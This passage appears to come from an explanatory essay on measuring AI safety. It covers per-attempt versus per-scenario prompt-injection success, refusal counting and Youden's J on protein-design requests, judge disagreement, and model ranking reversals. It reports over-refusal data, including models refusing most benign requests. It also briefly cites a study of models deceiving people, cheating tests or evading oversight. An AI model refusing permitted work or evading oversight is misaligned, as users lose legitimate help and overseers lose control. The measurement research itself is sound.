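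Higher one-attempt rates can't be extended this way. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, Gray Swan's attacks succeeded against that older model 4.7% of the time in one attempt, 33.6% in ten and 63% in 100. If every case had the same 4.7% chance per attempt, the rates would have reached 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The attacks evidently had little or no chance of succeeding in many cases. Rival models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had rates of up to 92%, so Opus 4.5 was more robust than some competitors, but this is little evidence of how they would compare at one attempt.

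The order of models does change in two of Anthropic's other tests, when the unit changes from attempts to scenarios. The computer-use test allowed 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. The browser test, in the version that Anthropic reported in May 2026, allowed 10 in each of 129. These are the rates with thinking on and Anthropic's additional safeguards off:

| Test | Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
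|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Computer use | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Browser | Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.0% | 78.3% |
| Browser | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% | 76.0% |

Sonnet 4.6 does worse than Opus 4.8 in both tests when attempts are counted, and slightly better when scenarios are counted. If every scenario gets the same number of attempts, the attempt rate equals the share of scenarios with at least one successful attack multiplied by the success rate within those scenarios. In the computer-use test, attacks on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded at least once in six scenarios, and 28% of the attempts in those scenarios worked. For Opus 4.8, there were seven such scenarios, and 14% of the attempts in them worked.

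In both reversals, the per-scenario result is weak evidence because it rests on one scenario in the computer-use test and about three in the browser test. Anthropic's red-teamers had also developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7 before trying them on other models, which probably made Opus 4.7 look worse. The safer reading is that a single attack attempt is more likely to succeed against Sonnet 4.6, and that the models are about equally likely to fail at least once.

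A safeguard can lower the share of attempts that succeed while the number of scenarios with at least one success rises. Anthropic's additional safeguards cut the success rate per attempt against Sonnet 4.6 in the computer-use test from 12.0% to 6.21%, but the number of scenarios with a success rose from six to nine. In the coding test, they lowered the rate for Mythos 5 from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with a success rose from 8 to 11 of 40. Anthropic attributes the coding increase to scenarios that went from no successes in 200 attempts to one, a change that could easily be chance. The scenario count gives one success the same weight as 200, so it is very sensitive to chance when success rates are near zero.

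With only 14 scenarios, each one changes the rate after 200 attempts by 7.1 points. VentureBeat reports that when an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was tested through a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6%, which matches 11 of 14 scenarios. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%, or 8 of 14. In a coding test, the same model withstood all 200 attempts.

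Comparisons between companies are harder because few developers publish such figures. When VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents in June 2026, only Anthropic showed how attack success grew with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 on known attacks, and Google published no prompt-injection test for its Gemini 3 models.

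## Refusals: full, partial and blocked

The attack success rate measures how often a model helped with harmful requests. Many tests measure refusals instead, but a refusal rate is harder to interpret because a model with a high rate may be refusing harmful requests, harmless ones or both. The rate also depends on whether the tester counts a partial answer as a refusal and how they count requests that a filter blocked.

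### The same requests, refused 0.1% or 94.6% of the time

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 requests for help with protein design. The requests form 47 sets of three. Within each set the task stays the same and only the target protein changes:

- **Benign:** a human protein with no biosecurity flags.
- **Borderline:** a protein from an organism that laboratories handle at biosafety level 3, or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority pathogen.
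- **Dual-use:** a toxin, or a protein from an organism that is on the US list of select agents or requires the highest biosafety level.

One set contains requests for a protein that binds tightly to a human receptor, then to a tuberculosis protein, then to a toxin from *Staphylococcus aureus*.

Each model answered every request five times. Three judge models from other companies then labelled each answer as compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal (the model deflects or does a different task), direct refusal or non-responsive (off-topic, cut off or empty). The final label was the most common one. One tested model, added later, had only two judges.

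The strict refusal rate, which counts both direct and indirect refusals, ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6.

Even within this study, "strict refusal" has more than one definition. The researchers define it in their methods as direct refusals and non-responsive answers, but their published rates for each model count direct and indirect refusals. GPT-5.4 Mini's strict refusal rate on the dual-use requests is 42.1% as published and would be 31.0% under the definition in the methods.

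Whether non-responsive answers count as refusals matters most when a judge malfunctions. In a follow-up test on 36 of the requests, one judge labelled many long technical answers non-responsive. With non-responsive answers counted as refusals, DeepSeek R1's refusal rate was 93.3% with no system message and 77.2% with a system message telling it to refuse if in doubt, which would suggest that the instruction made it more willing to help. Without them, the rates were 15.0% and 31.1%.

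The same follow-up shows how much a system message can change the order of models. Amazon Nova Pro refused nothing under three of the four alternative set-ups, but it refused 86.7% under the instruction to refuse if in doubt, more than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused 80.6% under the same instruction.

### Youden's J

A refusal rate on mixed requests can't separate a careful model from one that refuses nearly everything. Weidener and colleagues therefore also report Youden's J, a measure from medical testing:

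J = refusal rate on requests that warrant refusal − refusal rate on requests that don't

J runs from −1 to 1. A model that refuses everything scores 0, and so does one that refuses nothing. The researchers treat the dual-use requests as warranting refusal and the benign ones as not. These are the eight models that refused most often, apart from Claude Opus 4.6, whose results were almost the same as Opus 4.5's:

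| Model | Benign | Dual-use | All requests (rank) | J (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% (1) | 0.038 (13) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% (2) | 0.234 (7) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 75.0% (3, tied) | 0.671 (3) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 100% | 74.6% (5) | 0.677 (2) |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% (6) | 0.298 (6) |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% (7) | 0.787 (1) |
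| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 42.1% | 20.7% (8) | 0.379 (5) |

Grok 4.20, from xAI, ranks seventh by refusal rate but first by J, because it refused most dual-use requests and hardly any benign ones. Kimi K2.6 drops from first by refusal rate to thirteenth by J. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, the overall refusal rate rose by 16 percentage points while J fell by about two-thirds. Opus 4.5 already refused 100% of dual-use requests, so 4.7 could only add refusals of borderline and benign ones.

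J gives a percentage point of wrongly refused requests the same weight as a point of wrongly answered ones, but some people would weight them differently. Someone who thinks a single answer about a toxin could be catastrophic might prefer Sonnet 4.6, which refused all the dual-use requests, to Grok, which let 18% through. For a laboratory that works only on human proteins, only the benign column matters.

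Grok's first place is also uncertain, because each tier has only 47 requests and a model's five answers to the same request are likely to be similar. If those five answers always matched, the standard error of the 11-point gap between Grok and Sonnet 4.6 would be about 9 points.

### Which requests warrant refusal

J also depends on the debatable decision that dual-use requests warrant refusal. The tiers are based on the target protein and its organism, not on what the answer would enable someone to do. A protein that binds a toxin could lead to an antidote or a detection kit, and the dual-use requests all keep a legitimate research purpose. Weidener and colleagues concede that they can't tell justified refusals from excessive ones in the upper tiers without expert review. If most of these requests deserve an answer, a high J means only that a model reacts to the names of dangerous organisms.

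The researchers also wrote 15 requests that ask for harmful results and have no defensive or medical purpose. When these replace the dual-use requests, J changes a lot for some models. Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from 0.132 to 0.922 and GPT-5.4 Mini falls from 0.379 to 0.064, which reverses their order. Grok ranks first with either set. Gemini recognized openly harmful requests but answered most research questions about dangerous organisms, at least in part. GPT-5.4 Mini refused more of those research questions than of the openly harmful requests.

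All five authors work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and report encountering such refusals in their own work on tasks they consider routine. They probably have a commercial interest in models that refuse fewer biology requests, which is a reason to treat their choice of tiers and their description of Opus 4.7 as a regression with caution. The counts are easier to check because the main requests, labels and code are public.

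### Partial compliance

A yes-or-no count of refusals has to treat every partial answer as either a refusal or a full answer. In RefusalBench, nine of the 18 leading models (a group that excludes Llama 3.3, an older open model) refused fewer than half of the dual-use requests but gave partial answers to at least 10% of them. The next table shows two of the nine, with Grok for comparison.

| Dual-use requests | Gemini 3.1 Pro | MiniMax M2.7 | Grok 4.20 |
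|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 16.2% | 64.7% | 16.2% |
| Partial compliance | 64.3% | 19.1% | 2.1% |
| Direct or indirect refusal | 17.0% | 14.0% | 81.7% |
| Non-responsive | 2.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

Gemini and MiniMax refuse at similar rates, while Grok refuses far more often and so looks stricter. However, Grok fully complies as often as Gemini does, and MiniMax fully complies four times as often as either.

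Gemini's partial answers could be closer to help or to refusal, depending on what they leave out, but the labels don't record that. Weidener and colleagues say that partial answers range from full protocols with a disclaimer to answers about a harmless related topic. Only 32.4% of the nine models' 540 partial answers gave a safety-related reason. Partial and indirect answers were also more common on benign requests (18.0%) than on dual-use ones (13.5%), so many were probably incomplete for reasons other than safety.

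Other studies use only two categories, refusal and compliance, and they classify partial answers differently. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) instructed its judge not to count an answer to only part of a request as a refusal. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts an answer as a refusal if it stays on the topic of a harmful request but omits the usable details. An answer that explains how a poison works but leaves out the doses could therefore count as compliance in the first study and as a refusal in the second.

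The judge in *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) had a middle category for hedging, but it still labelled replies as engagement when Claude models pointed the user to sources of support instead of helping with a harmful request. This made the models' measured refusal rates too low.

### Three places where a request can fail

A refusal can happen at three points. A filter may block the request before the model answers, the model may decline, or another filter may withhold the finished answer. The user gets no help in any of these cases, but the model itself refuses only in the second case.

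Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, counted full, partial and blocked refusals separately. The September 2026 study tests whether a model that has refused a large request becomes more willing to grant a smaller one. To find suitable requests, Jordan first sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six models, once each. A written refusal counted only if two judges from other companies both classified it as a refusal. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

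| Model | Blocked by a filter | Written refusals | Written refusals, share of all prompts | Written or blocked, share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 794 | 790 | 10.3% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19 | 928 | 12.1% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 146 | 1,029 | 13.4% | 15.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 1,344 | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0 | 1,599 | 20.9% | 20.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 1,990 | 26.0% | 26.0% |

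Opus 5 has the lowest refusal rate of the six models if only refusals that the model writes itself count, and the third highest if blocked prompts count too. The filter blocked 794 prompts, 517 of which came from sets that their creators had labelled benign. A developer comparing Opus 5 with Gemini 3 Flash for ordinary work would choose a different model depending on whether the refusal rate includes blocked prompts.

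A third way to count leaves blocked requests out of both the numerator and the denominator. Jordan gives Opus 5's judged refusal rate as 11.5%, which matches 790 refusals among the 6,870 prompts that the filter let through. Leaving out blocked requests is reasonable for studying how the model responds to conversation, since the wording of earlier turns doesn't affect the filter's blocks in the way it affects the model, but the result isn't the refusal rate that users experience.

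Weidener and colleagues instead recorded every filtered answer as a direct refusal. All of the Claude models' refusals of the 15 openly harmful requests came from a filter. These models' J values therefore describe Anthropic's service, not the models alone. A change in the filter could explain some or all of the extra refusals by Opus 4.7.

The researchers automatically recorded "safety policy" as the reason for every filtered answer, without showing those answers to the judges. This also weakens one of the study's arguments. "Safety policy" was the recorded reason for 99.8% of the Claude models' strict refusals, which the researchers take as a sign that a few standard texts were used for very different requests.

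*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) records one of four outcomes for each prompt: answered, refused by the model, blocked at input or blocked at output. Readers can then combine the counts to suit their question.

### Keywords and judges

Keyword lists both overcount and undercount refusals, just as they do harmful answers. On Jordan's prompts, GPT-5 mini's refusal rate was 32.8% when measured with a list of common refusal openings and 20.9% when measured by the judges. GPT-5 mini often begins with a refusal phrase and then answers anyway. Opus 5's rate was 7.0% with the list and 11.5% with the judges, because Opus 5 tends to open its refusals conversationally. GPT-5 mini's refusal rate was 4.7 times Opus 5's with the list but only 1.8 times with the judges.

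The judges also made some errors. Jordan reports that one author labelled 100 of the answers by hand, concentrating on difficult cases. The two judges gave the same label to 89 of these, and the author agreed with that label on 81. In seven of the eight disagreements, the judges labelled the answer a refusal and the author labelled it compliance.

A small detail in the keyword list used to detect refusals can hide a real difference in refusal rates. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B what to do in situations such as allocating housing assistance, with the person described as either American or North Korean. The model refused 58 of 60 North Korean prompts and 33 of 60 American ones, a ratio of 1.76. The original filter missed 20 of the North Korean refusals because they spelled "can't" with a curly apostrophe, which would have lowered the ratio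 to 1.15.

That filter was used to remove refusals before a test for biased language, which is common practice. Kashif and colleagues point out that the denominator of the bias rate is then unknown unless the report also gives the refusal rate. Putting the refusals back didn't solve the problem, because most of the bias measures counted a polite refusal as unbiased, which made the group that the model refused more often look better treated.

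A classifier for harmful content can't replace a refusal count, because it detects unsafe content and a refusal contains none. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) tested a version of Gemma 2 9B on 250 safe prompts. The measured rate of wrongful refusals was 36.0% with keyword matching and 0.0% with Llama Guard 3, a classifier of this kind.

### Why detail is harder to judge than refusal

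Judges often agree on whether a model refused but not on whether its answer was dangerous. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, October 2026) studied harmful requests with some parts translated into Chinese or Spanish. In a pilot, two language models judged the same 2,376 answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash. They agreed on whether the model had refused for 97.9% of the answers. Their disagreements were split 25 in one direction and 24 in the other, so both judges found almost the same refusal rate.

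The judges also labelled an answer as unsafe compliance if it gave practically useful help with the harmful request. The rate of unsafe compliance was 6.4% with one judge and 17.4% with the other. The stricter judge flagged 147 of the 152 answers that the other had flagged, plus 266 more. This suggests that the two applied the same criterion but required different amounts of detail to flag an answer.

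A threshold on detail is less stable than a threshold on refusal because more answers lie close to it. Most answers clearly decline or clearly don't, so moving the line for refusal slightly changes few labels, whereas usefulness to a criminal comes in degrees. If 80 of 100 answers are plain refusals and the usefulness of the other 20 is spread evenly between 0 and 10, two judges will both count 80 refusals. But if one judge requires a usefulness of 8 to label an answer unsafe and the other requires 5, the first will count 4 unsafe answers and the second will count 10.

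The advantage of counting refusals shrinks when a model gives many half-answers, since these are close to the threshold for refusal. Weidener and colleagues argue that this problem doesn't affect their refusal rates. The three judges each chose a different label for only 2.0% of the answers, and nearly all of those answers ended up labelled as some kind of refusal or as non-responsive. They conclude that the judges disagreed about the type of refusal, not about whether there was one. That doesn't follow, because the researchers broke ties by choosing the most restrictive label. Only two of the five labels are forms of compliance, so any three different labels include at least one that is more restrictive than compliance, and the tie rule always selects such a label.

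A threshold on detail can still work, though. In the main experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the same two judges agreed much better, and changing the judge moved Gemini's unsafe rate only from about 6.9% to 8.5%. The researchers didn't establish why. Two people also labelled 185 answers from four models. They agreed on all but one of the 183 answers that both had labelled as clearly safe or unsafe, so the written criterion was usable. Against the final human labels, the automatic judges made two or three errors on refusal and seven or eight on unsafe compliance, nearly all of them safe answers flagged as unsafe.

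### Refusals per step and per task

An AI agent may need dozens of model calls to finish one task. If a single refusal ends the task, a low rate per step can become a high rate per task. With a 2% chance of refusal at each of 20 steps, and independent steps, the at-least-once formula gives:

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%

At 5% per step, it gives 64%. Weidener and colleagues make the same point about protein design, where a refusal at any stage can stop the whole workflow, but they measured only single requests.

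Refused tasks stop early, so the refusal rate per step depends on whether the denominator is steps taken or steps planned. In 100 tasks planned at 20 steps each, there would be about 33 refusals in some 1,660 steps taken, or 2%. Dividing by the 2,000 planned steps would give 1.7%.

The 33% figure is also based on the assumption that every task carries the same risk of refusal. If refusals are concentrated in a few tasks, the same average rate per step gives a lower rate per task, as with repeated tries at harmful requests. Testers therefore have to run whole tasks to measure the rate per task.

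When an agent can continue after a refusal, the refusal may change what the model does next. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B at first refused none of a set of ordinary tasks, but refused 14.8% of them after the researchers added 20 examples of refusals to its context. The rate for Qwen3 30B rose only from zero to 0.8%.

Jordan found that making a more extreme request first raised one model's compliance and lowered another's. The main experiment used 60 requests for a negative opinion, such as which advertising agency is most complacent. Asked directly, Opus 5 complied 29.3% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.7%. When the request followed a more extreme version, which the model usually refused, Opus 5 complied 65.8% of the time and Gemini 1.7%. Two models with similar refusal rates on single requests can therefore behave very differently in a longer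 exchange.

Studies of agents also differ in what they call a refused task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) uses a different rule for each of two security tests. In Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, a run counts as refused only if it failed and either its last message looks like a refusal or a filter intervened. In BOTS v1, a test of defensive work, a run counts as refused if any message looks like a refusal or a filter intervenes at any point, so a refused run can still earn points for a correct answer.

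*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares refusals after one exchange with the share of whole tasks that end in refusal. Llama 3.1 8B had a much higher refusal rate on whole tasks. The two tests also used different prompts and tools, so the number of steps may not explain the difference.

### Counting refusal text by token

The share of a model's output that consists of refusal text is a poor measure of how often the model refuses, because refusals are usually short. If a model declines 50 of 100 requests in 30 tokens each and answers the rest in 600 tokens each, it refuses half of the requests, but refusal text makes up only 4.8% of its output. Doubling the length of each refusal would raise that share to 9.1%, even though the number of refusals would stay the same. This measure also misses requests that are blocked before the model writes anything,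 because they add no tokens.

Counting by token is more useful within partial answers. For example, it could show that warnings grew from 5% to 20% of the text between two versions of a model with the same refusal rate. But token counts cover only the text that is present, so they can't show whether the model left out the one step that mattered.

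## When the ranking of models reverses

Changing the counting unit, the threshold or the number of tries nearly always changes a model's harm rate, but it less often changes which of two models has the higher rate. Someone choosing between the models needs to know that order. It can reverse for four reasons: the models' scores are distributed differently, their answers differ in length, failures cluster on a few requests, or the judge makes more errors on one model than on the other.

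### Thresholds and crossing curves

When every answer has a harm score, such as a toxicity score or the length of the copied text, a model's harm rate is the share of its answers that score above a threshold. Plotting this rate against the threshold gives a curve for each model. If one model's curve is never below the other's, no threshold can reverse their order. If the curves cross, each model has the higher rate at some thresholds, so two testers using different thresholds could reach opposite rankings from the same answers.

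Statisticians call the case without a crossing first-order stochastic dominance. Write S(t) for the share of answers above t. Model A is at least as harmful as model B by this standard if:

S_A(t) ≥ S_B(t) for every t

A's mean, median and every percentile are then at least as high as B's. The same is true of any average that gives extra weight to severe answers, so people who disagree about how much severity matters would still agree on how the two models rank.

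The mean score and the rate at one threshold can be enough to show that the ranking of two models reverses. For a score between 0 and 1, the mean equals the area under the curve of rate against threshold, so a model with the higher rate at one threshold but the lower mean must have the lower rate at some other threshold. This applies to mGPT-13B, which reproduced more passages exactly than mGPT-101 but had a lower mean ROUGE-L.

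The ranking of two models can also reverse more than once as the threshold rises. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 1,052 simulated situations that might lead a model to deceive people, cheat on tests or evade oversight. A judge model compared each answer with a checklist of warning signs, and the score was the weighted share of signs it found. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored above 0 in 74.1% of the situations and GPT-OSS-20B in 66.5%. At the study's usual threshold of 0.3, GPT-OSS-20B had the higher rate, at 58.7% against 55.3%. DeepSeek-V3.2 was higher again among the most extreme scores, where its top 5% began at 0.940 and GPT-OSS-20B's at 0.886.

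Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, proposed ranking language models by stochastic dominance. Because the curves of real models often cross somewhere, they also used two weaker conditions:

- **Second-order dominance** compares the average of each model's worst 1% of outputs, worst 5%, and so on up to 100%. A model that does worse at every percentage is the worse choice for anyone who is averse to risk, even if the curves cross.
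- **Almost dominance** measures how badly a pair of models violates the condition. It adds up the squared gaps between their percentiles wherever the order is wrong and divides by the total for all percentiles. The result is 0 for full dominance and 0.5 when neither model is ahead.

In a comparison of 12 models on following instructions, the percentile curves gave no clear order, but the averages of the worst outputs did. Flan-T5 ranked close to last by nearly every method but sixth by mean win rate, a common leaderboard measure of how often a model beats the others, regardless of how bad its worst outputs are.

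Nitsure and colleagues also had five open models from 2023 continue about 20,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, ten times each. The first-order and second-order rankings agreed, with MPT 30B the least toxic and Llama 2 70B the most. But Falcon 40B moved from fourth place to second when the researchers scored each continuation together with its prompt. So even a ranking that takes every threshold into account can change when the classifier scores different text.

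These rankings also don't rule out a crossing, because Nitsure and colleagues order the models by each model's average violation against all the others, which produces a complete ranking whether or not the curves cross. Someone who needs the order to hold at every threshold still has to look at the curves.

### Answers of unequal length

Let r be the share of answers that contain something harmful, c the average number of harmful tokens in such an answer, and L the average length of all answers. The harm rate per token is then r × c/L. If B has the higher rate per answer, A has the higher rate per token exactly when:

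r_B / r_A < (c_A / L_A) / (c_B / L_B)

If harmful passages are equally long in both models, the right side is L_B/L_A. The ranking then reverses when the ratio of B's answer length to A's is greater than the ratio of B's share of harmful answers to A's. In the invented example with answers of 50 and 500 tokens, these ratios were 10 and 2.5. If harmful text grows in proportion to answer length, the right side is 1 and the ranking cannot reverse.

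The ranking of two models can reverse between any two counting units where one contains the other, such as users and messages or requests and tries. This can happen because models differ in how many harmful smaller units occur within each harmful larger one. For example, a model whose failures affect fewer users can still produce more harmful messages if each affected user gets many of them.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.5 come close to such a reversal. In the earlier illustration, a rise from 10 to 13 claims per answer just cancelled the gain in reliability per claim. With 14 claims, the newer model would have given more faulty answers than the older one.

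### Failures on many requests or on a few

Suppose model K fails 2% of the time on every request. Model M fails 30% of the time on a tenth of the requests and never on the rest. The next table gives the share of requests with at least one failure, assuming independent tries.

| Tries per request | Model K | Model M |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 6.6% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 7.6% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 10.0% |

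Model M has a higher failure rate than model K when each request is tried once, but K's rate is higher from the fourth try onwards. M's rate cannot exceed 10%, because M never fails on 90% of the requests, while K's rate approaches 100% as the number of tries increases.

With one try per request, the models' ranking depends on their average chance of failure. After very many tries, it depends on how many requests have any real chance of failing. K has ten times as many such requests as M, but M fails on its own 15 times as often as K does on its own. Because 10 is less than 15, the ranking reverses here too, by the condition for nested units.

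A plot can also rule out a reversal. It shows, for each model, the share of requests whose chance of failure per try exceeds each value from 0 to 1. If one model's curve is never below the other's, that model has at least as high a rate at every number of tries, because the chance of at least one failure in n tries, 1 − (1 − p)^n, rises with the chance per try, p. K's curve is at 100% up to a chance of 2% and then drops to zero, while M's stays at 10% up to a chance of 30%, so the curves cross and the plot doesn't rule out a reversal.

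The clearest measured example compares two attack methods on one model, rather than two models. Text augmentation overtook ADV-LLM by 15 tries. In the beta model that Feng and colleagues fitted to such data, the average chance of success on one try is a/(a + b). One method can therefore have a higher average than another but a smaller a, in which case it will eventually fall behind as the number of tries grows.

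A tester doesn't need thousands of tries to predict a reversal. In simulations with 159 requests, Feng and colleagues found that 50 tries per request estimated a and b nearly as precisely as 1,000 tries did.

### Judges that treat models differently

If a judge's error rates differ between two models, its errors can reverse the models' ranking. If switching judges changes the label on at most a fraction q of each model's answers, each harm rate moves by at most q and the gap between them by at most 2q, so two models whose rates differ by more than 2q keep their ranking.

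*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gives an idea of the size of q. The study had judge models apply reworded versions of a safety policy. The judges still ranked the items from safe to unsafe in a similar order, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.94, but 2.9% to 7.4% of the items switched between pass and fail. If q is 7.4%, the bound guarantees the order of two models only when their rates differ by more than 14.8 percentage points.

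The gap usually moves by less than the bound, because many labels change in the same direction. Adding irrelevant version numbers and committee notes to the policy changed 2.5% to 10.5% of the verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. If a change like this affects two models about equally, it raises both rates but does not change their order.

*EmbodiSafety* (2026), which tests how well models recognize and respond to physical risks, shows that changing the judge can reorder the models or leave their ranking unchanged. Two other judge models rescored the answers that GPT-5 had judged. On one of the test's two parts, Claude Sonnet 5 lowered all five models' scores by 0.9 to 1.2 points, and the ranking stayed the same. Gemini 3.7 Flash raised three scores by up to 1.5 points and lowered the other two, which reordered three models that had been within 1.9 points of one another.

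The wording of a judge's instructions had much larger effects in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang wrote 12 versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 use each version to label six models' answers to 400 HarmBench requests. DeepSeek V3's harm rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the versions, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 percentage points.

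DeepSeek V3 had the highest harm rate under every version, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest or tied for it. On average, fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models changed order between any two versions. The least stable pair was GLM-5 and Sonnet 4.6. GLM-5 had the higher rate under all six versions that told the judge to check an answer claim by claim, averaging 14.9% against 11.2%. Under the versions that asked for one overall verdict, both models averaged about 17%.

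Requests for copyrighted text caused most of the movement. The measured harm rate for these requests varied by 39.6 points across the 12 versions, and no other category varied by more than 5.4 points. People can disagree about whether a close paraphrase of a song is harmful, so small changes in wording may change the verdict. The harm rates of models that often write such paraphrases would then change more than those of models that refuse.

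### Which measured reversals are real

A reversal consists of two gaps with opposite signs, and both must be larger than sampling error. For the reversals between language models in the next table, a gap counts as real if it is at least about twice its standard error.

| Cause | Study | Models | Measure 1 | Measure 2 | Gaps larger than sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Luo and colleagues | mGPT-13B, mGPT-101 | Exact match: 1.56%, 0.56% | Mean ROUGE-L: 8.4, 10.1 | Both |
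| Threshold | Kumarage and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-OSS-20B | Score above 0: 74.1%, 66.5% | Above 0.3: 55.3%, 58.7% | Only measure 1 |
| Threshold | Cooper and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B, Pythia 12B on *Sandman Slim* | 0.1% threshold: 0.43%, 0.36% | 50% threshold: 0.12%, 0.26% | Neither |
| Spread | Pozzobon and colleagues | text-curie-001, GPT-J 6B | Toxic continuations: 10.7%, 8.5% | Prompts with at least one: 24.7%, 27.4% | Neither |
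| Spread | Anthropic, computer use | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 | Attempts: 12.0%, 7.14% | Scenarios: 6 and 7 of 14 | Neither |
| Spread | Anthropic, browser | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Attempts: 50.7%, 40.0% | Scenarios: 76.0%, 78.3% | At most measure 1 |
| Judge | Nguyen and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, Qwen3 8B | Classifier: 60%, 34% | Rubric: 8%, 20% | Only measure 1 |
| Judge | Feng and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench classifier: 97.6%, 92.6% | Second judge: 88.0%, 88.6% | Only measure 1, barely |
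| Judge | Zhang | GLM-5, Sonnet 4.6 | One claim-by-claim version: 26.6%, 19.4% | One overall-verdict version: 15.0%, 16.8% | Only measure 1 |

Only the mGPT reversal clearly passes. In most of the other rows, the models may be about equal by one of the measures, but a buyer who saw only the larger gap would think one model clearly safer. None of these reversals results from length alone, though GPT-5.5 is still the closest example.

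Larger reversals came from changing the prompts or the definition of a failure. Llama 2 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B swap order between *Harry Potter* and *1984*, with a gap of more than 20 points on each book. Claude Opus 5 refuses less often than Gemini 3 Flash if only written refusals count, and more often if blocked requests count too. Replacing the refusal rate with Youden's J moved Grok 4.20 from seventh place to first. Weidener and colleagues report that the same change put DeepSeek R1 last, with a J of −0.004, because it refused benign requests slightly more often than dual-use ones. In these cases the two measures capture different things, so more data wouldn't bring them into agreement.

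Small tests can't reliably rank models that rarely fail. At one try per request, K fails 2% of the time and M 3%, and a test needs about 3,800 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At 20 tries per request, about 45 requests per model are enough, but the ranking reverses because K's rate rises to 33% and M's to only 10%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test with no harmful answers can show. With 520 prompts, a model with a 0.5% harm rate is about 14 times as likely to give no harmful answers as one with a 1% rate. A model with a 0.05% rate is only 1.3 times as likely to do so as one with a 0.1% rate. If two models both give no harmful answers, one could easily have twice the harm rate of the other.

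### Studies in which rankings held

When Kumarage and colleagues varied their threshold from 0.1 to 0.5, the ranking of the 11 models hardly changed, and only models in the middle swapped places. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, stayed above 0.95 for every pair of thresholds.

The main reason is probably that the models' rates were far apart, ranging from 14.5% to 72.7% at the threshold of 0.3. The rates also fell smoothly as the threshold rose, with no cluster of scores just above or below any one value. The researchers reused the same answers and the same judge's labels throughout, so only the threshold changed.

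Neighbouring models can swap places even when the rank correlation is above 0.95. For 11 models, the rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/1,320, where d is the number of places each model moves. If five separate pairs of neighbours swap, ten of the 11 models move by one place and the correlation is 0.955. The result is therefore good evidence that the safest models in the test continue to rank well above the least safe ones, but weak evidence about the order of any two models with similar rates.

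The order may also change at thresholds above 0.5. At 0.3, glm-5 had a much lower rate than MiniMax-M2.5 (14.5% against 24.1%). But the top 5% of glm-5's scores began at 0.714 and MiniMax-M2.5's at 0.672, so glm-5 probably looks slightly worse at a threshold of about 0.7. This comparison also calls for caution because the threshold analysis is inconsistent with the study's main results. In the threshold analysis, only 2.9% of glm-5's scores are above 0.5, but in the main results, about 5% are above 0.714.

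A bias benchmark gave similarly stable rankings. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) put about 400 questions to nine models from 2025, in versions that differed only in the user's sex, race or religion. A judge model compared the answers across versions and scored the bias. The researchers kept only questions that had reached a minimum score during development. Raising that minimum from 1.25 to 3 left the order of the models almost unchanged, and changing the weights in the score swapped only models with adjacent ranks.

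This threshold decides which questions stay in the test, not which answers count as harmful, and it removes the same questions for every model. Staab and colleagues average the scores of the remaining questions, so moving the threshold doesn't reclassify any answer. The judge also saw three answers to each version at once, which reduces the effect of chance. The ranking's stability shows that it doesn't depend on a few mild questions, but the models' score curves could still cross.

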